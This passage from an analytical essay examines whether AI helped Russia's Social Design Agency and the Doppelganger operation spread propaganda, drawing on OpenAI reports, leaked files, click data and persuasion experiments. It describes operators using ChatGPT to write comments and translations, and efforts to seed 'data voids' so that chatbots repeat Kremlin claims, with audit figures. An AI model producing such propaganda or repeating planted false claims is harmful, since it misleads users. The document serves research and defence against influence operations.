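ChatGPT played a small part in the operation. Operators used it to write promotional posts and replies to Substack users, but not the articles or the country reports. One operator also used it for German posts on the Telegram channel "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), and another made logos for a dozen such channels. The social media posts got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, one step above Doppelganger's rating in 2024.

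The ban did not close the institute. Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared its information, but on 3 September the institute's site was still online with new posts appearing, as Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. IBI issued an unsigned statement insisting that it was a legitimate think tank, but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

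OpenAI did not attribute IBI to the SDA, Gambashidze's agency. It said it could not determine how the operators in Russia, the institute and a handful of real people who had represented the institute in Israel were related. Journalists made the link to the SDA in October. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) used leaked SDA files to show that the agency had targeted Israel since at least early 2023, and described fake "expert centers" as one of its newer tactics there.

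The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli "think tank" turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) summarises the evidence on IBI. SDA documents contain plans to set up organisations abroad that would pose as independent research centres. IBI registered as an Israeli non-profit in July 2025. Its leaders had links to other organisations that promoted pro-Russian narratives. IBI listed the United Nations, UNESCO, the World Bank and two other bodies as partners, but all five said they had never worked with it.

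The false partners show that IBI was deceptive, which OpenAI had already established, but they don't point to the SDA. The plans do, as does the fake think tank in "Projects 2026", which was also meant to rely on other institutes' work. But a plan to create such centres is weaker evidence than an order or payment for IBI, and the summary cites neither. The SDA was probably involved, but this hasn't been proven. The Insider also wrote that ChatGPT had produced the material IBI published, which contradicts OpenAI's account.

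Within hours of the investigation, pranksters replaced the institute's website with a catalogue of underwear modelled by a man with Gambashidze's face. The prank took an afternoon and damaged the site more than eight weeks of account bans had. The spoof, titled the "Ilya Boxer Institute", included a Boxer Sovereignty Index, signed by "Rotten Reliable News". The Insider did not identify the pranksters.

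### Deterred, or only displaced?

The sanctions have so far failed by the Treasury's standard, because the agency's behaviour has not improved. This is not very surprising, since the Russian state commissions and pays for the SDA's work. A freeze on Western assets does not affect the agency's main source of income, and Gambashidze can do his job without travelling to the West.

There is better evidence that outside pressure made the agency's work harder, but most of it concerns leaks and platform enforcement rather than sanctions. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova had a list of questions drawn up for Gambashidze and Tupikin. She wanted to know why Gambashidze had kept notes of closed meetings, how a foreign intelligence agency had "easily penetrated" the network, and whether either man worked for one. By June 2025 a colleague was reporting to her on Gambashidze's movements and on work to physically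 disconnect the webcams and microphones in office laptops. Suspicion of the agency's own director would have left less time for propaganda. The precautions did not prevent a second leak, and its screenshots appear to come from Zakharova's own account.

Meta says disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and it credits years of defensive pressure with breaking Doppelganger into smaller campaigns. The British sanctions list has similar examples. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned an organisation called Caspian 2030 as a new vehicle for the SDA's work in former Soviet countries, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*. Two pro-Kremlin news sites from a different network, Euromore and Golos, stopped operating regularly after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025, but within five months Britain was sanctioning their replacements.

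But pressure may not explain all of the agency's moves. More people now ask chatbots about politics, and a propaganda agency would want to influence the answers even if nobody had blocked its forged newspapers. Its attention to Armenia followed the electoral calendar.

The sanctions on ordinary employees could work differently from those on the companies. A translator or cartoonist has more to lose than Gambashidze from a travel ban and a public listing, and may have hoped to work for a foreign client. If enough of them leave or ask for more money, that will hurt the agency. Britain listed most of these people only in May 2026, and there is no public evidence yet that any have resigned.

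## Did AI make the propaganda more effective?

AI can help a propagandist produce more text for the same money, put that text in front of more people, or change the minds of more of those who read it. Each is a form of uplift, meaning that AI lets an operation do something it otherwise could not do, or could do only at greater cost. An operation can achieve one of these gains without the others, for example if it uses AI to double its output for the same money but still has no readers.

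In May 2024 OpenAI reported that all five operations had used its models to generate more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. It added that they did not appear to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI did not measure whether the posts persuaded people, which would have required questioning those who had seen them.

OpenAI gave no figure for the extra output, but other documents show that the agency had translation costs to cut. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) mentions at least 27 invoices for translation, worth thousands of dollars. One from December 2023 lists six files whose names match articles on forged *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. A few months later, OpenAI caught one of the four clusters using its models to translate articles. Nobody has shown that the models replaced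 the paid translators, but they could do the same job for very little money.

### What OpenAI could not see

OpenAI's evidence covered only three months and only its own models, and the operators had other tools. According to Meta's records, which the FBI obtained with a warrant, the operators had apparently used AI to make images and videos for Facebook adverts attacking American politicians. Some of the Pages involved had names like "CNN California".

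OpenAI also had no comparison with the same operation working without AI. The closest substitute is Doppelganger's own past: investigators at Meta and EU DisinfoLab found very little authentic engagement in 2022, and OpenAI found very little in 2024. This suggests that AI did not greatly increase the operation's reach, but the comparison is crude because the platforms had spent those two years learning to block the operation.

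In *Propagandists are using AI too*, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) responded to OpenAI's report by calling on AI companies to be open about such misuse. The case for this is strong because social media platforms and AI developers each have only part of the evidence. A platform can see how a post spreads but usually can't tell which model wrote it, while the model's developer can see the text being generated but often can't track it afterwards. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting that its products did little harm, so outsiders need enough detail to check its claims.

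### About a hundred clicks per item

The best data on Doppelganger's reach come from two servers examined by BayLfV, the Bavarian domestic intelligence agency. BayLfV's *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* reports 828,842 clicks and 7,983 "campaigns" created between May 2023 and July 2024. Each campaign is one entry in Keitaro, the operators' tracking program, and is usually a link to a single article.

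That works out at about 104 clicks per campaign, but the true average must be higher. Keitaro deletes old click data automatically, so the click count covers only 250 days from 1 November 2023, while the campaign count includes earlier campaigns. The average can't be much higher, because the operators seem to have been testing the system until October and sharply increased their output then. Even if half the campaigns had come before November, the average would be about 208.

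Other features of the data make the audience look too large. BayLfV concludes that the operation reached more than three quarters of a million users, but one person can click several times, and the operators clicked on links to test them. Some links also led to genuine articles that suited the campaign, such as a report by the public broadcaster NDR about a Ukrainian refugee who did not want to go back to the war. But the two servers were only part of the operation, so its total audience was larger than these figures show. The average per item is more useful than the total, although it could hide a few successes.

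Interest in even the most popular articles faded within 24 hours, so the operators had to keep publishing to hold any attention. Cheaper text could plausibly have increased Doppelganger's reach only by letting them publish more articles, which would bring more clicks even if each article did no better than before.

The number of new campaigns peaked at 337 in the last week of May 2024, the week OpenAI announced its bans. The European elections were days away, and OpenAI has not said when it closed each account. Still, losing those accounts did not visibly slow the operation.

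### What the agency told the Kremlin

The Social Design Agency described its work in much grander terms. One document in the US affidavit sets a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany. Another proposes a network of 200 Twitter accounts, four for each American state, that would gain a million followers within a year.

*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report claiming that the agency's bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The agency's records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator", so nearly all of the comments must have been automated. The broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reports that this bot network bombarded Ukrainian state institutions and media. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people the agency reached in the West.

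The agency also used opinion polls to measure its success. It wanted the far-right party Alternative for Germany to poll at 20 per cent, and set the same target for the National Rally in France. It also wanted 55 per cent of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory over Russia. In a document written after the European elections of June 2024, the agency cited the gains of right-wing parties as "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". These parties had many other reasons for doing well, and the agency offered no way to separate its own contribution. It conceded in the same document that a far-right victory might not help Russia, since Italy's Giorgia Meloni supports Ukraine.

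Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the agency was exaggerating its impact to its clients in the Kremlin, and that anxious Western coverage helped it do so. The affidavit supports him. In one document, the agency reports that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project" and lists 15 publications about it, including ones from Meta, *Wired* and *Le Monde*. Although these publications exposed the agency's methods, it could use them as evidence that the project had been noticed.

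Rid's argument is a good reason to ignore the agency's claims of success. It can't prove that the campaigns had no effect, because documents written to impress a client are poor evidence either way. But the click data suggest the effect was small, and *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), which draws on hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration, concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes".

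### Can a contractor profit without persuading anyone?

If the Kremlin pays the agency for volume, AI is useful to the agency even if nobody reads the results. The leaked files give this idea some support. One project for Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments. A manual for a campaign in Ukraine required ten comments and three teasers with every article. One instruction to commenters was to write "a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman" who thinks aid to Ukraine should be cut. That instruction would work unchanged as a chatbot prompt, and someone may have used it as one.

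The agency had a quota for comments, but the published documents do not show that it earned more for each extra one, and its poll targets suggest that its clients also wanted results. Any profit from using AI might also be temporary, because a client who learns that comments now cost almost nothing can demand more of them or pay less. Profit is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of why the agency adopted AI. Because the agency may have adopted it for that reason, the adoption itself is not evidence that AI-written propaganda works.

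Other operations have made the same choice. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, studied nine state-linked or similarly established campaigns and found that all had increasingly adopted generative AI, often with poor results, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create political content or defend against manipulation. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes overshadows more ordinary uses of AI, where efficiency is a main concern.

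### What happens when people do read it

Experiments that measure persuasion directly show that even old models could write persuasive propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia and summed up each article's main claim in a sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write three articles on each topic. Each participant read articles on two of the topics and, as a control, rated the claims from the other four without reading about them.

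| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 nearly matched the human propagandists by itself and beat them with a little human help. Goldstein and colleagues thought their results might be a lower limit, since models were improving and a real campaign could show people many articles instead of one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's would probably do at least as well at this task.

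The experiment was very unlike a social media feed. Participants had agreed to read the articles and answered questions straight afterwards, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or failed attention checks. Most people had probably never thought about several of the claims, which makes large shifts easier to produce. In a feed, people scroll past posts, and other users can warn them, as they did on 9GAG.

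A rough calculation shows why reach matters more here than writing quality. Suppose, very generously, that all 104 people who clicked on an average Doppelganger item read it to the end and reacted like the participants in the experiment. The original human propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, or about 24 people, and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1 points, or about 20 people. Switching from human writers to GPT-3 would lose the operation about four readers' agreement per item. A much better model might win a few more than that, but reaching another thousand readers would add far more.

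AI may be more persuasive in conversation than in articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger or tailoring its arguments to the person. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. These findings matter a great deal for what future operations could do, but they have little bearing on Doppelganger in 2024, which relied on articles and short comments.

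### DC Weekly, before and after AI

DC Weekly, a propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, allows a before-and-after comparison that isn't available for Doppelganger. Researchers usually attribute the site to Storm-1516 rather than Doppelganger. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. The evidence comes from the model's notes, some of which the operators carelessly published on the site. According to one, an article favoured Republicans and Trump because the "provided context" required it.

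For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier period earlier that year. They left out the two months before the change, when the operators had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about guns, crime and international news. The team could not rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

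To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom were included in the analysis. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI gave the operators much more text without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility. However, the older articles were copied from other outlets, so the study does not show how the model would compare with hired propagandists. It also does not measure how many people read the site.

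DC Weekly did reach a very large audience with one story, a false report in late 2023 that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. This is the best evidence that AI can help propaganda reach more people, since the AI-rewritten articles made the site look like a working newsroom. But AI contributed indirectly. The yacht story was a carefully made fiction, and it spread because prominent people repeated it.

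The SDA kept the reposts, and the attempts to debunk the story, in a folder called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", meant for the presidential administration. Lyndell attributes the story to Doppelganger. The folder could show that the two operations worked together, which would fit other signs of coordination in the leaked files. It could also mean the SDA was taking credit for another team's success, as one would expect from Rid's argument.

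A similar hoax, about a flat in Dubai supposedly connected to Zelensky, also reached many people. Schemes' *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links it to the SDA and notes that one X post about it has had about 1.5 million views. So some of the agency's stories do spread, despite its low average.

### Will distribution remain the bottleneck?

OpenAI's later cases mostly support the view that finding an audience is harder than writing the propaganda. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned after an earlier ban. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos, translate them into French and write prompts for other companies' video generators. They posted some of the videos on channels with an AI-generated newsreader.

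The operation achieved little. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The TikTok and YouTube channels did better, with about 1,900 followers each, and one video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further. OpenAI first rated the operation Category 3 on the Breakout Scale because British websites seemed to have become its partners. It lowered the rating to Category 2 after VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without their owners' knowledge. VIGINUM also noted that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta exposed it, which suggests that disclosure can change how propagandists work.

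Another case involved Rybar, a Russian pro-war media group known for its Telegram channel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the banned users generated and translated posts for Rybar and also supplied a wider network of accounts with no visible connection to it. Some AI-generated posts from a single batch had tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The model is unlikely to explain the difference, since the posts came from the same batch.

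AI could also make propaganda easier to distribute. Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on more convincing accounts and websites. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could maintain those accounts for months and talk to the people who reply. Fraudsters already do something similar. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a Cambodian network that used adverts to lure Indonesian men to a fake dating agency, where a chatbot greeted them before human scammers took over. The network's own messages suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though it still relied on adverts to reach them.

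Chatbots could themselves become a channel for distributing propaganda. If a chatbot repeats a false story, the story reaches someone who asked a question and may trust the answer, and the propagandist needs no fake followers to spread it. This was the aim of the SDA's Project 2026. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, commissioned a test of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that the models gave 128 answers each and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 per cent of them.

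Those rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. GDI based its questions on "data voids", subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media do not. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject will find mostly Russian claims. The test therefore measures how chatbots behave in the worst conditions and does not show how often real users ask such questions.

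"Repeated" also covers answers that included the source and a warning. When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated one, or about a fifth of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about a third. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating it as fact.

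GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before. The test had only 34 matched answers, too few to show whether blocking works.

Other audits give very different figures, largely because they test different things. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts, and found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of the responses. Its definition includes Al Jazeera, and a response can cite a source without endorsing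 it.

These tests show a real weakness in chatbots, which can pick up a false article whether a person or a model wrote it. AI makes it cheaper to fill many data voids at once, but nobody has yet shown that Doppelganger's articles changed what chatbots tell ordinary users or what those users believe.
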